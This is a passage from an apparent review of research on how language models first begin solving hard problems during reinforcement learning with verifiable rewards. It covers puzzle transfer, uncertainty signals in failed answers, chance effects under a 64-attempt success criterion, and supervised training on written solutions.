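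Sun and colleagues found the same with Manufactoria. Practice on puzzles that involve matching color patterns prepared the model for the target puzzles, but practice on equally difficult puzzles that treat colors as binary digits did not. Saving successful programs and reusing them in later steps made the jump come earlier, though learning after the jump was slower. Even with partial credit, the model never produced a complete solution on a harder family of puzzles.

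Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for signs that a model is close to solving a problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps and measured how uncertain the model was about each next token in its failed answers. When the model later solved a problem, a larger share of the uncertainty in its earlier failed answers tended to fall near the beginning. On problems that remained unsolved, the model settled on one continuation sooner.

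They then restarted training twice from the same checkpoint, changing only the random sampling. The run with more early uncertainty moved an average of 120 training problems from unsolved to solved, compared with 118 in the other run. But it also moved 116 from solved to unsolved, compared with 103, so its net gain was smaller. It still did better on all three sets of held-out problems.

Many of these changes could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. A model with a constant 1% chance of success per attempt would meet that criterion 47% of the time, so a problem could switch between solved and unsolved without any learning.

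Their training method weights failed answers according to this early uncertainty. It solved more held-out problems than the standard method in the first 50 steps, but about the same number later. With 256 attempts per question, it solved three more of the 30 questions on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, which is a gain of 10 percentage points.

### Training on written solutions

Supervised training avoids the zero-reward problem by showing the model every step of a solution. For the task of following transitions, Huang and colleagues prove that it can teach a model to solve problems at lengths where reinforcement learning from a random start gets almost no signal. The proof assumes new problems throughout training, so it doesn't cover a model that repeats a few long solutions for many epochs.

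That kind of run would be closer to the original grokking experiments than either pattern in RLVR, because the text would stay fixed and next-token accuracy would show when the model had memorized it.
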